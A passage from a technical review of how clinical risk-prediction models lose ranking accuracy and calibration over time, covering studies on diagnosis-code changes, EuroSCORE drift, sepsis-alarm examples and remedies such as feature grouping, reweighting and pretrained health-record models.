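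The score fell slowly through 2014 and most of 2015, then rapidly between October and December 2015. Lee and colleagues had already translated the old codes into the new system and shortened every code to its first three characters. Unlike in MIMIC-III, the drop therefore cannot have come simply from codes that were new to the model. Doctors and billing staff used the same codes differently after the switch.

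The speed of the fall is a little surprising. In the data for predicting heart failure a year ahead, patients with prediction dates in those three months averaged about 20 recorded visits. Most of those visits must have taken place before October and so carried translated old codes. The network may have relied heavily on the latest visits, or something else about the patients may have changed at that point too. With only about 570 such patients a month, a monthly AUROC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.05, so a single low month would prove little. But the fall continued over three months and appeared for both heart failure and stroke.

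These tasks were hard even without a change of codes. For every patient who developed heart failure or stroke, Lee and colleagues chose a similar patient who did not, matched on age, gender and number of visits. Guessing would therefore be 50% accurate, and a model can't do better just by predicting more strokes in older people. They also trained six kinds of sequence model on records up to September 2015 and tested them on patients from 2016 onwards. The models predicted heart failure with 62% to 64% accuracy 90 days ahead, but only 53% to 54% a year ahead.

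It is unclear how much of the fall came from the model being outdated. A new model trained on only a few months of new records predicted heart failure a year ahead with an AUROC of 0.58, while a similar model also trained on older records reached 0.66. The first model scored low mainly because it had too little data, so its score is a poor guide to what was attainable after the switch.

### Ten years of heart-disease predictions in England

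Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues asked in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (2022) whether more complex models lose more accuracy on later years than the simple scores doctors already use. They used general practice records from England, linked to hospital and death records, for 1.1 million people aged 35 or over. The models predicted heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease over the next five years.

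The study compared three kinds of model, all fitted to the same population. BEHRT is a transformer that reads a person's diagnoses, medications, tests and procedures in time order. QRISK3, Framingham and ASSIGN are established risk scores that use a short list of factors, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, rather than a sequence of events. The random forests used the same factors as those scores.

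In random splits, BEHRT was far ahead:

| Model | Heart failure | Stroke | Coronary heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHRT | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Random forest with QRISK3's factors | 0.897 | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| QRISK3 | 0.895 | 0.874 | 0.838 |

Li and colleagues trained the models on people whose predictions started in 2000 or earlier and tested them on each year up to 2010. They used people from 1999–2000 as the reference with no time gap. Every model's AUROC fell as the gap grew, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease. BEHRT and the random forests lost more AUROC than the established scores did. BEHRT was still the best model for all three diseases, but the forests ended up with no substantial advantage over the scores.

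A test in other regions gives a sense of scale, although it measures a change of place rather than time. Li and colleagues trained the models without data from three regions in the north of England, then tested them there. BEHRT's AUROC was 0.022 to 0.044 lower than in the random splits, while the other models' AUROC fell by only 0.003 to 0.014. BEHRT still scored higher than QRISK3, at 0.909 to 0.932 compared with 0.830 to 0.883.

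BEHRT's larger losses make sense because it uses many more inputs. These can include any of 6,366 medical codes, and changes in medical practice or recording can affect all of them, whereas age and blood pressure are harder to redefine. Li and colleagues suggest that deep-learning models lose more accuracy when the population changes because they learn the patterns of their training population so well. They distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, since BEHRT performed very well on held-out people from the same population.

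Some of BEHRT's lead in the random splits may come from how the study selected people. People counted as disease-free only if they had at least five more years of records, and the data ended in 2015. Anyone whose prediction started after 2010 could therefore enter the study only by developing the disease. If BEHRT could identify recent records, for example from newer drugs, it could have used a recent start as a sure sign of disease. The factors in the older scores carry much less information about the year. The tests on 2000 to 2010 avoid this problem because everyone in them could have had five years of follow-up. This is one reason to trust BEHRT's lead there more than its 0.95 in the random splits.

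Like EMDOT's tests on cancer registries, Li and colleagues' main test across years leaves no time for five-year outcomes to become known, so its results are slightly too favourable. They also ran a more realistic version with a five-year gap and yearly retraining, in which the AUROC varied by less than 2% between test years.

### How far random splits mislead

Zhou, Chen and Lipton tested the effect of random splits more widely than any other study in this section, using data from six sources. They trained models on a random selection of patients from all years, then calculated the test scores separately for each year. For most years and datasets, these scores were higher than those of any model that a hospital could have trained by then. Because the comparison is within each year, differences in difficulty between years cannot explain the higher scores.

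However, the random-split model had seen patients from the test year and usually had more training data. A hospital can't have either advantage on launch day, so the random split is too optimistic whichever mattered more. But some of the gap may come from the extra training data rather than from changes in medicine or record-keeping.

Random splits can also favour a model that does worse on later years. On random splits of US cancer-registry data, a feedforward network had the best or joint-best AUROC for predicting five-year survival in breast, colon and lung cancer, but it beat logistic regression by only 0.003 to 0.006. When Zhou, Chen and Lipton tested the models on later years, logistic regression overtook the network once the training data were about 30 years old for breast cancer, five years old for colon cancer and four years old for lung cancer. In national COVID-19 data, the network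 and boosted trees stayed ahead of logistic regression for only about seven months.

Complicated models sometimes keep their lead in later years. Boosted trees beat both other models at every age of the training data for breast cancer and deaths among people waiting for a liver transplant. In the English records, BEHRT's lead over QRISK3 was 0.06 to 0.11 in random splits, and it lasted through ten years of change. A small lead in a random split is a poor reason to choose a complicated model, but a large lead may last.

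### Sudden and slow losses

The sudden losses all coincide with known changes in recording. Deaths in MIMIC-III became harder to predict from raw item codes when the software changed in 2008, and predictions from US claims failed quickly after the new diagnosis codes were introduced in October 2015. In the cancer registries, several models' AUROCs fell sharply around 2003, when the registries dropped the EOD 10 scheme.

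Matching dates don't prove what caused a fall in accuracy, since researchers usually look for a cause after they have seen the fall. The evidence is strongest for MIMIC-III, where Nestor and colleagues removed most of the loss by merging the codes. It is weaker for the insurance claims, where translating the codes did not prevent the fall and may have introduced errors.

The rate of gradual accuracy loss varies between studies. In the data from Zhou, Chen and Lipton, AUROCs for people waiting for a liver transplant were fairly stable from 2005 to 2017. In the national COVID-19 data, AUROCs rose and fell from month to month. They did so in much the same way for newly trained models, so some months were harder to predict than others. The English models lost accuracy steadily over ten years, by different amounts for different diseases. In Ji and colleagues' scan of insurance claims, fewer than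 5% of tasks before the pandemic showed a clear loss of more than 0.01 after one year.

A single figure for yearly loss would therefore be misleading. A hospital that plans to predict deaths can't rely on a rate from a sepsis study, and a rate measured between two software changes doesn't account for the next one. Guo and colleagues point out that the three-year groups they had to use in MIMIC-IV cannot show how quickly performance deteriorated. The sepsis model might have lost about 0.01 a year, or most of the 0.09 in a single month.

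## Why can predicted risks go wrong while the ranking of patients stays right?

Most of the losses described so far are in AUROC, which measures only ranking. Doctors act on the predicted risks themselves, which can become badly wrong without any change in AUROC. Calibration drift means that predicted risks match observed frequencies less well over time. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, note that calibration usually suffers more than ranking when a model moves to a new place or period.

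### When every patient's odds halve

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A risk of 40% corresponds to odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If every patient's true odds fall to half the predicted odds, a patient with a predicted risk of 40% has a true risk of 25%, and one with a predicted risk of 10% has a true risk of about 5%. The first patient still ranks above the second.

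Suppose a hospital's sepsis model sorts 1,000 patients into four risk groups and is perfectly calibrated. A few years later, half as many patients develop sepsis. The patients who develop it look the same as before, and there are still 860 patients without it, so this is a pure label shift.

| Predicted risk | Patients at first | With sepsis | Patients later | With sepsis | True risk later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
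| 40% | 100 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 25% | 200 | 50 | 175 | 25 | 14% |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 285 | 15 | 5% |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 390 | 10 | 3% |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 930 | 70 | 8% |

The AUROC is 0.74 in both periods. Staff respond to any predicted risk of at least 20%, so the top two groups trigger alarms. In the first period, 90 of 300 alarms (30%) are correct, compared with 45 of 255 (18%) in the second. Nurses therefore go from answering between three and four alarms for each real case to answering almost six. Sensitivity is still 64% and specificity 76%, so a report with only these figures and the AUROC would not show this change.

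If the model gave the true risks, only the 80 patients in the top row would reach 20%, the level at which staff had decided to act. The other 175 alarms are for patients with a true risk of 14%.

A new treatment could also halve the odds of sepsis among the same 1,000 patients. The AUROC would then rise from 0.737 to 0.739, a difference too small to notice. It rises because the remaining sepsis cases are slightly more concentrated in the two high-risk groups (67% of cases, up from 64%).

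Something similar happened in heart surgery. EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after a heart operation. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* found in 15 years of national data that the death rate among patients in their eighties halved, to 4.4%, while their average EuroSCORE stayed high.

### Calibration as a regression

To measure these errors, analysts fit a regression of the outcomes on the model's own predictions. They use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 for a risk of 50%, negative for lower risks and positive for higher ones:

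log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The calibration slope is b. Analysts usually fix b at 1 and estimate the intercept, a, which shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low on average. Halving everyone's odds subtracts ln 2, or 0.69, from their log-odds, so the sepsis model has an intercept of −0.69 on the later patients and its slope is still 1.

A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too spread out. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of 75%, and a predicted risk of 10% to a true risk of 25%. *Perioperative risk scores* points out that such a model may still give reliable risks for patients in the middle of the range.

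The type of shift affects which of these numbers moves. The table assumes that the model was well calibrated to begin with.

| Shift | Intercept | Slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Moves by the log of the change in the event's odds | Stays at 1 | Stays the same |
| Covariate shift, if the model is right for every kind of patient | Stays at 0 | Stays at 1 | Can rise or fall |
| Concept shift that changes everyone's odds by the same factor | Moves | Stays at 1 | Hardly changes |
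| Concept shift that makes an important input less informative | May move | Usually falls below 1 | Usually falls |

The condition in the second row rarely holds, because most models give the wrong risk for some kinds of patient. If more of those patients arrive, both the intercept and the slope can change even though each patient's true risk stays the same. New ways of measuring the inputs can have the same effect. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites Luijken and colleagues, who found that changes in measurement caused miscalibration in nine real examples.

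### Calibration drift in real records

The best-known study of calibration drift is *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), by Davis, Lasko and colleagues. They built seven models to predict which patients would develop sudden kidney damage in hospital, using data from patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, and tested them on each of the next nine years. The models used standard regression and machine-learning methods, and none was a sequence model.

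Van Calster and colleagues report that the AUROCs stayed at roughly 0.75 while kidney injury fell from 7.7% of admissions to 6.2%. All seven models overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew over the years for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network.

The falling event rate can explain only part of this. If the change had been a pure label shift, the intercepts of all seven models would have fallen by about 0.23, and a predicted 10% would have meant a true risk of about 8%. Davis and colleagues link the differences between models to changes in how the inputs related to kidney injury.

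Machine learning models do not always drift less than regression models. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis on the same hospitals, also predicted death within 30 days of admission. For that outcome, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest. A readmission study by Iwagami and colleagues found that regression drifted less. According to the review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, the study's logistic regression had calibration slopes of about 1 on later patients, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for random forests and boosted trees.

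Heart surgery provides the largest documented errors. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of EuroSCORE on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | Start of the period (2001) | End of the period (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed deaths | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted divided by observed | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. The predicted risk rose partly because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. But fewer died, probably because care had improved, which may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients.

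In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared EuroSCORE II, a newer version of EuroSCORE, with five new models trained on UK operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested on those from 2017 to 2019. The performance of all six models declined over time, and EuroSCORE II's dropped markedly. Boosted trees and a random forest performed best.

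However, this is weak evidence about calibration. The study's main measure is the geometric mean of five scores, including AUROC, net benefit and 1 minus the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed rates across groups of patients with similar predicted risk. Doubling that error from one percentage point to two would lower the combined score by only 0.2%, even though two points is a very large error when fewer than 3% of patients die.

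A journal reviewer objected that the combined score mixes different aspects of performance. *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) replied that a single score helps to rank models when the separate measures disagree. Such a score may be useful for choosing a model, but it does not show whether the ranking of patients or the predicted risks got worse.

A related study by Sinha and colleagues covered 227,087 UK operations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports the study's AUROCs as about 0.83 for boosted trees and random forests and 0.82 for EuroSCORE II. The machine-learning models' calibration drifted less than EuroSCORE II's but was not significantly better overall.

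In the English study of heart disease and stroke by Li and colleagues, calibration worsened most for heart failure, the only one of the three diseases whose incidence changed substantially over the years. This suggests that changing incidence may be a cause of drift. The transformer, BEHRT, remained the best calibrated on later patients, followed by QRISK3, which was less accurate for people at high risk. The study reports calibration as curves, without intercepts or slopes, so the size of these errors is hard to compare with those in heart surgery.

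Retraining every year kept the AUROCs stable but barely improved calibration. Li and colleagues suggest that retraining can correct for changed links between inputs and disease but not for a changed event rate. This can't be true in general, since a model trained on recent patients learns the recent rate. The design of the test is a likelier explanation. Five-year outcomes take five years to become known, so even the newest training records were always more than five years older than the test records, and many were much older. The incidence of heart failure had changed again by the time of the test. A hospital that predicts death within a week would not have this problem.

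### A low slope without much passage of time

Calibration on later patients can also be poor because the model was never well calibrated. An overfitted model fits chance patterns in its training data, so its predictions are too extreme for any new patients, including those from the same year. Calibration slopes also vary between types of model. *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms* compared seven models for distinguishing type 1 from type 2 diabetes, and their slopes ranged from 0.80 to 1.50 on the same patients. A slope of 0.6 on later patients is therefore evidence of drift only if the slope was closer to 1 on held-out patients from the training years.

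Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026) made both measurements in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*. Their boosted-tree model estimates how likely a patient is to be very thirsty after an operation, using six facts about the patient and the surgery, such as blood loss and operating time. They trained and tested it on patients from January 2023 to March 2024, then tested it on 152 patients from the next five months.

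| | Held-out patients, same period | Later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 278 | 152 |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Intercept | −0.03 | −1.23 |
| Slope | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Share with a predicted risk of at least 50% | 55% | 70% |

With a slope of 0.58, a tenfold difference in predicted odds between two patients corresponds to only about a fourfold difference in true odds. A slope this low within months of training suggests overfitting, though the slope of 1.05 on held-out patients is evidence against overfitting to the training patients. The model could still have learned patterns specific to those 15 months, which a random split would not reveal.

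Zhan and colleagues also found no change in the patients that would explain the result. Thirst was about as common as before, and none of the six inputs differed significantly between the periods, so it is odd that many more patients had predicted risks above 50%. The inputs may have occurred in different combinations, or staff may have changed how they recorded or prepared the data.

The later group is also small. Only 75 of its patients did not have the outcome, while Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation for the lower slope, because its 95% interval (0.45 to 0.79) does not overlap with that of the earlier slope (0.88 to 1.22). The cause remains unknown, so the later slope of 0.58 is not a reliable measure of how fast such models lose calibration.

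### When does a calibration error change decisions?

A calibration error affects an alarm system only if it moves patients' predicted risks across the alarm threshold. Net benefit measures the consequences by subtracting false alarms, weighted by the odds at the threshold, from correct alarms. At a threshold of 20%, the odds are 0.2/0.8, so each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a correct one.

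The sepsis model's net benefit is initially (90 − 210 × 0.25) / 1,000, or 0.038. After the odds halve, it falls to (45 − 210 × 0.25) / 930, or −0.008. Ignoring every alarm would give a net benefit of 0, so the hospital would now do better to switch the model off, even though its AUROC is still 0.74. With corrected risks, the model's net benefit would be 0.005, slightly better than switching it off.

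A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of flagging everybody and of flagging nobody. It can show that a badly calibrated model is still useful. On the later patients, the thirst model had a higher net benefit than both alternatives at thresholds from about 1% to 74%. At 50%, it gave 74 correct alarms and 32 false ones, for a net benefit of 0.28, compared with 0.01 for flagging everybody.

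The main evidence that calibration drift may be harmless comes from *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024). Its researchers, some of whom work for the health-software company Dedalus, trained transformers to detect kidney injury, sepsis and delirium (sudden confusion) at two German hospitals. They tested the models on data from 2018–2021 at a community hospital and from 2019–2021 at a heart and diabetes centre. No AUROC changed significantly between years.

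Calibration changed for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre, but not for kidney injury. The researchers suspected that kidney injury looked stable only because it was more common, which made its curves steadier. To test this, they reduced the number of patients and then the share with kidney injury, but still found no drift. Their remaining explanation is that the kidney injury label came from laboratory values, while the sepsis and delirium labels came from diagnosis codes, which depend on coding habits.

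Despite these changes, the decision curves did not differ significantly between years at the thresholds of interest. This is plausible because the community hospital's calibration curves were inaccurate mainly at high predicted risks, while the alarm thresholds for sepsis and delirium were below 3%. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% should trigger an alarm even if the true risk is 30%.

The alarms at that hospital did change, however:

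| Community hospital | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Patients with a sepsis alarm | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |

Even if every patient with sepsis had triggered an alarm, at most 14% of the alarms could have been correct in 2018, and at most 10% in 2021. The rise in alarms began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it came from the growing number of measurements in each patient's record.

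The 53 extra alarms per 1,000 patients barely change net benefit because the sepsis threshold was 2.67%, which implies that one correct alarm is worth about 36 false ones. The extra alarms therefore reduce net benefit only as much as losing 1.5 correct ones would. But the researchers had set the threshold to balance the rates of missed cases and false alarms, not by asking staff how many false alarms they would accept. Nurses with limited time might judge the increase quite differently.

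The researchers also equalised the event rate across years before comparing the decision curves. This helps isolate changes in the model's behaviour, but it leaves out the harm caused by a change in the event rate. In the sepsis example, restoring the original 140 cases would bring the net benefit back to 0.038 and hide the whole loss. Equalising probably had a much smaller effect in the German data, because the event rates there changed less.

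The heart centre, whose models came from the same automated procedure, had no such rise in alarms. The share of its patients with a sepsis alarm was 12.8% in both 2019 and 2021. *Validation is not enough* followed several systems in live use and found a pattern similar to the community hospital's, with intercepts and slopes drifting while AUROCs stayed acceptable.

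## Which ways of building a model help it hold up in later years?

Hospitals can correct predicted risks after launch, but some of the worst declines in a model's ability to rank patients by risk are easier to prevent while staff are building it. The remedy with the strongest evidence is to have someone who knows the data group together the items that measure the same thing. Training on more years of records usually helps as well. Algorithms that search for lasting patterns have had mixed results, and pretraining on large numbers of patients has improved some predictions and worsened others.

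### Grouping measurements by meaning

Nestor and colleagues sorted the 181 items in their MIMIC-III data into 68 clinical concepts by hand. Their white-cell count, for example, combines three items from the old record software with one from the new. Glucose combines finger-stick, serum and whole-blood readings. They converted the values in each group to a common unit and averaged them. Combining items also reduced the share of missing values from more than 90% to 78%.

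The table shows AUROCs on later years before and after grouping, for models that Nestor and colleagues retrained every year on all earlier data. "None" means no later year was worse than 2003.

| Model | Death: average | Death: largest drop | Long stay: average | Long stay: largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 → 0.81 | 0.13 → 0.01 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.11 → none |
| Random forest | 0.76 → 0.85 | 0.29 → 0.06 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.10 → 0.03 |
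| LSTM | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.22 → 0.13 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.07 → 0.02 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.18 → 0.07 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.01 → none |

Grouping improved every model on both tasks, although the LSTM still lost up to 0.13 in AUROC when predicting death. Some of the improvement is unrelated to time, since grouping also raised the AUROC for death in random splits, from 0.71 to 0.85 for logistic regression and from 0.70 to 0.84 for the LSTM. This is probably because the models had fewer inputs and the data had fewer gaps.

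Nestor and colleagues also tried two automatic alternatives. The first, principal component analysis (PCA), replaces many columns with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. They used it to reduce the 543 numbers per hour to 68. On later years, PCA did consistently worse than the raw items, and a more flexible compression method did no better.

The likely reason is that PCA combines columns that rise and fall together. The old and new heart-rate items hardly ever appear in the same patient's record, so PCA can't match them from their values, even though they measure the same thing. The new item's column was empty before 2008, so PCA would have given it no weight.

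Testing on a random split that mixed the years would have led some researchers to choose PCA, which raised the AUROC for predicting death from 0.71 to 0.79 for logistic regression and from 0.70 to 0.75 for the LSTM.

The other alternative matched the written name of each item to concepts in the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical vocabulary. This kept logistic regression and the GRU-D working to some extent after the software change, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. Nestor and colleagues don't explain why the results differed from those of manual grouping. One possibility is that their procedure gave priority to the most specific concept in each name, which could put a finger-stick glucose and a serum glucose in separate groups.

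Manual grouping takes clinicians' time, and a list made for MIMIC does not fit another hospital's software. Nestor and colleagues already knew the new system's items when they made the groups, whereas a hospital's own staff would have to add each new item to the right group when the software changed. Until they did, the model would be missing its inputs.

Grouping can help with diagnosis codes too. Lee and colleagues found that codes cut to two or three characters gave a higher AUROC than full-length codes, and they suggest that many full codes are too rare for a model to learn from. For predicting heart failure a year ahead, cutting to three characters reduced the number of codes from 6,629 to 1,474. But their models still lost accuracy after the code change of October 2015, since grouping can't correct for doctors using an old code and its replacement differently.

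### Searching for patterns that last

Grouping depends on someone knowing what has changed. Other methods try to make a model robust without that knowledge. They compare several training periods and discourage the model from relying on patterns that hold in only some of them. For instance, a high lactate might be a sign of sepsis in every period, while a repeated lactate test is a sign only in periods when doctors repeat the test because they are worried.

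Let R_1, R_2 and R_3 be a model's average error in three training periods.

| Method | What training tries to minimise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | The average error over all patients |
| Worst-group training | The largest of R_1, R_2 and R_3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The average error, plus a penalty if the periods need different final weights |
| Distribution matching | The average error, plus a penalty if the model's summaries or predictions differ between periods |

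A neural network turns a record into an internal summary, then uses a final set of weights to turn the summary into a risk. Invariant risk minimisation adds a penalty when the best final weights differ between periods. The best weight for the repeated test will differ, so the penalty pushes the network to leave that test out of the summary.

Of the several versions of distribution matching, one matches the averages and correlations of the summaries, and another compares the predictions. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the period from the summary, while the main network is trained to make that prediction less accurate. These penalties don't use outcomes, so researchers can also include recent patients whose outcomes are not yet known.

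Guo and colleagues tested all of these methods on MIMIC-IV. They trained networks on patients from 2008–2016, grouped into three periods, and tested them on patients from 2017–2019. For distribution matching, they also tried adding 100 to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019 to the training data, without their outcomes.

No method reliably beat ordinary training on the same years. Some versions did significantly better and others significantly worse, mostly by small amounts. Differences in AUROC ranged from −0.003 to 0.050. The paper does not specify which sign means an improvement, but its conclusion that the methods failed suggests that 0.050 was a loss.

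In the example of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, the model trained in the ordinary way on 2008–2016 data missed three cases and raised 29 false alarms. The model trained adversarially with 1,500 extra patients also missed three cases and raised 28 false alarms.

Training on more recent data made a clearer difference. With ordinary training, models using data from 2008–2016 had an AUROC up to 0.049 higher than those using only 2008–2010, although they also had about three times as many patients to learn from. A model trained on 2017–2019 data had an AUROC up to 0.071 higher than the 2008–2016 models.

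The methods failed partly because they hardly changed the models. When Guo and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty on patients from 2014–2016, small penalties tended to perform best, and larger ones did not improve results on later patients. Guo and colleagues also cite theoretical work on why invariant risk minimisation and worst-group training often fail in practice, and why distribution matching fails when the event rate changes.

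Suppose 14% of patients develop sepsis in one period and 7% in the next. A perfect model's predictions would average 14% in the first period and 7% in the second, but a penalty for any difference between the two sets of predictions pushes both averages towards the same number, which must be wrong for at least one period. In Guo and colleagues' data, the share of patients with a long stay was between 28% and 31% in the training periods and 35% in the test period.

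Three periods also give few examples of how a hospital can change. If a pattern held from 2008 to 2016 but not in 2017, comparing the training years could not have revealed the problem.

### Adjusting old records to resemble new ones

Soon after a known change, a hospital has many old records and a few new ones. Lee and colleagues developed a method for this situation and tested it on the change of diagnosis codes, using insurance claims and models that read a patient's visits in order. Their procedure has four steps:

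1. Measure how often each code appears among patients whose prediction dates fall between October and December 2015.
2. Give each earlier patient a weight, chosen so that the weighted code frequencies come close to the new ones.
3. While choosing the weights, also match compressed summaries of the patients' visits, because code frequencies alone ignore the order of events.
4. Train the prediction model on the earlier patients, multiplying each patient's error by that patient's weight.

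Calculating the weights requires the new patients' codes but not their outcomes, so an insurer could in principle do it after three months, without waiting a year to see who developed heart failure.

Lee and colleagues tried the weights with six sequence models, two diseases and three prediction windows, and tested on patients from 2016 onwards. The AUPRC improved in all 36 comparisons, but only by 0.002 to 0.020. For predicting heart failure a year ahead, the GRU's AUPRC rose from 0.578 to 0.596, while guessing would score about 0.5 on these matched patients. The consistency is encouraging, but the comparisons are not independent because they reuse many of the same patients.

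They found a much larger gain over a model trained only on the few new records, but this is weaker evidence that the weights help. That experiment had no model trained on the old records without weights, so most of the gain could come from having more patients.

Weighting can correct a change in the mix of patients but not a change in what a code means. Suppose 10% of old patients have a code for chronic heart disease, compared with 20% of new ones. A weight of 2 for old patients with the code, and 0.89 for the rest, brings the weighted share to 20%. But if the code became more common because doctors started using it for milder disease, new patients with the code are at lower risk than old ones, and a model trained on the weighted data would still reflect the old, higher risk.

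Lee and colleagues also tested two adversarial methods on the same data. One changed the AUPRC by between −0.001 and 0.002, and the other improved it by at most 0.010. These results are weak, like those from MIMIC-IV.

A newer study, *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable. It presents ExtraCare, a method that builds on distribution matching. ExtraCare separates a patient's summary into a part that predicts the outcome and a remainder that reveals which period the data come from. It links both parts to groups of diagnosis codes so clinicians can see what the model treats as lasting and what it treats as specific to one period.

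Hu and colleagues used diagnosis codes from a network of US clinics, mostly from outpatient care. They trained transformers on 78,786 patients from 2012–2021 and tested them on patients from 2022–2023. The models predicted whether the next visit would include a heart failure diagnosis and, separately, which diagnoses it would include.

| Method | Heart failure: AUROC | Share of next diagnoses in the model's top five |
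|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on 2012–2021 | 0.914 | 76% |
| Adversarial training | 0.928 | 76% |
| Matching of uncertainty as well as summaries | 0.951 | 81% |
| ExtraCare | 0.955 | 83% |
| Fresh model trained on 2022–2023 | 0.972 | 84% |

ExtraCare closed about 70% of the AUROC gap between the old model and the fresh one, and nearly 90% of the gap in the other score. However, the next-best method's AUROC was only 0.004 lower.

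These results are open to serious doubt. Hu and colleagues write in one place that they kept the version of ExtraCare that scored best on the test set, and in another that they chose versions of the other methods using validation patients from the training years. If both statements are accurate, ExtraCare had an advantage that the other methods lacked and that a clinic could not have. The heart-failure task may also be easier than it sounds. Staff recorded heart failure at 21.7% of visits, so many of the cases were probably people who already had the diagnosis.

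ExtraCare needs data from patients in the later period, but not their outcomes. Hu and colleagues used 500 such patients. A clinic launching a model in January 2022 would have had no patients from 2022 yet, so it could apply the method only after the first days or weeks of use.

### Pretraining on many patients

The methods so far train a model for one task, using only the records of patients who are suitable for that task. Pretraining also uses other patients' records. The model first learns to predict which codes will appear next in a patient's history, and researchers then adapt it to predict deaths or long hospital stays. A model that has learned how illnesses usually develop might depend less on the coding habits of a particular year.

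Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, tested this idea on records from Stanford's hospitals. Their method has three steps:

1. **Pretraining.** A transformer or a GRU reads a patient's record day by day and predicts the next day's codes for diagnoses, procedures, medicines and laboratory tests.
2. **Summarising.** The researchers freeze the network, so its weights no longer change, and use it to turn each patient's history into 800 numbers.
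3. **Prediction.** A logistic regression learns to predict the outcome from those 800 numbers.

The comparison model was a logistic regression on thousands of yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a code had appeared in the past week. The researchers trained both models to predict four outcomes in adults admitted in 2009–2012, then tested them on patients from 2013–2016 and 2017–2021. The outcomes were death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, transfer to intensive care and readmission within 30 days. For all but readmission, the models made their predictions at the end of the first day.

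The paper's headline result is that the pretrained transformer's AUROC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for the simpler model. That average covers only the tasks on which accuracy clearly declined. The results for individual tasks are less uniform:

| Task | Fall in AUROC: simpler model | Fall in AUROC: pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Long stay, average of the later periods | 4.5% | 1.3% |
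| Transfer to intensive care, 2017–2021 | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Readmission, 2017–2021 | 4.4% | 7.3% |

On every task except readmission, the pretrained model ranked patients better than the simpler one in both the training years and later years. When predicting death, the simpler model showed no clear decline, much like the models in the MIMIC-IV studies.

Calibration results were mixed, and pretraining sometimes made calibration worse. There is little other evidence on calibration. *FoMoH* (2025), an evaluation of pretrained health-record models, lists most earlier models as tested only on how well they rank patients.

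The transformer also differs from the simpler model in processing events in order and using broader categories for each code, so comparing the two can't show that pretraining caused the improvement. The broader categories group codes automatically. For example, a code for earwax in both ears also counts as "impacted earwax" and as "other disorders of the external ear". A better control is a network of the same design trained directly on each task, without pretraining. The pretrained model ranked patients at least as well as this network on every task, but it was less well calibrated for long stays and deaths in 2017–2021.

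In their Stanford study, Guo and colleagues also tested whether more pretraining data helps. They increased the number of pretraining patients from 36,000 to 1.8 million and tested on patients from 2020–2021. The transformer generally improved as the number grew, while the GRU did better with the smaller sets. But the smallest set covered 2009–2012 and the largest covered 2009–2019, so the larger sets were also closer in time to the test patients. The transformer's improvement could come from size, recency or both. Pretraining on samples of different sizes from the same years would separate the two effects.

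Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, tested a larger transformer, pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients, on data from a children's hospital in Toronto and from MIMIC-IV. They split the patients at random, so their results show how well the model transfers to other hospitals, not to later years.

After further pretraining on local records, the transformer's average AUROC over eight tasks was 0.901 in Toronto and 0.848 in MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.855 and 0.807 for boosted trees trained locally. The boosted trees still predicted long stays better in both places. The further pretrained transformer needed only 128 labelled patients per task to match boosted trees trained on all the data. If that also holds after a change of record software, a hospital could rebuild its models much sooner, but this study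 did not test that.

The Stanford model ignores any code outside its fixed list of 65,536. When transferred, it therefore used 51% fewer recorded events in Toronto, and 31% fewer in MIMIC-IV, than models pretrained on each hospital's own data. For the same reason, it would miss codes that come into use after pretraining. The model also requires records in a common format called OMOP, so a hospital that uses another format has to map its records first.

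### Recent years or all years

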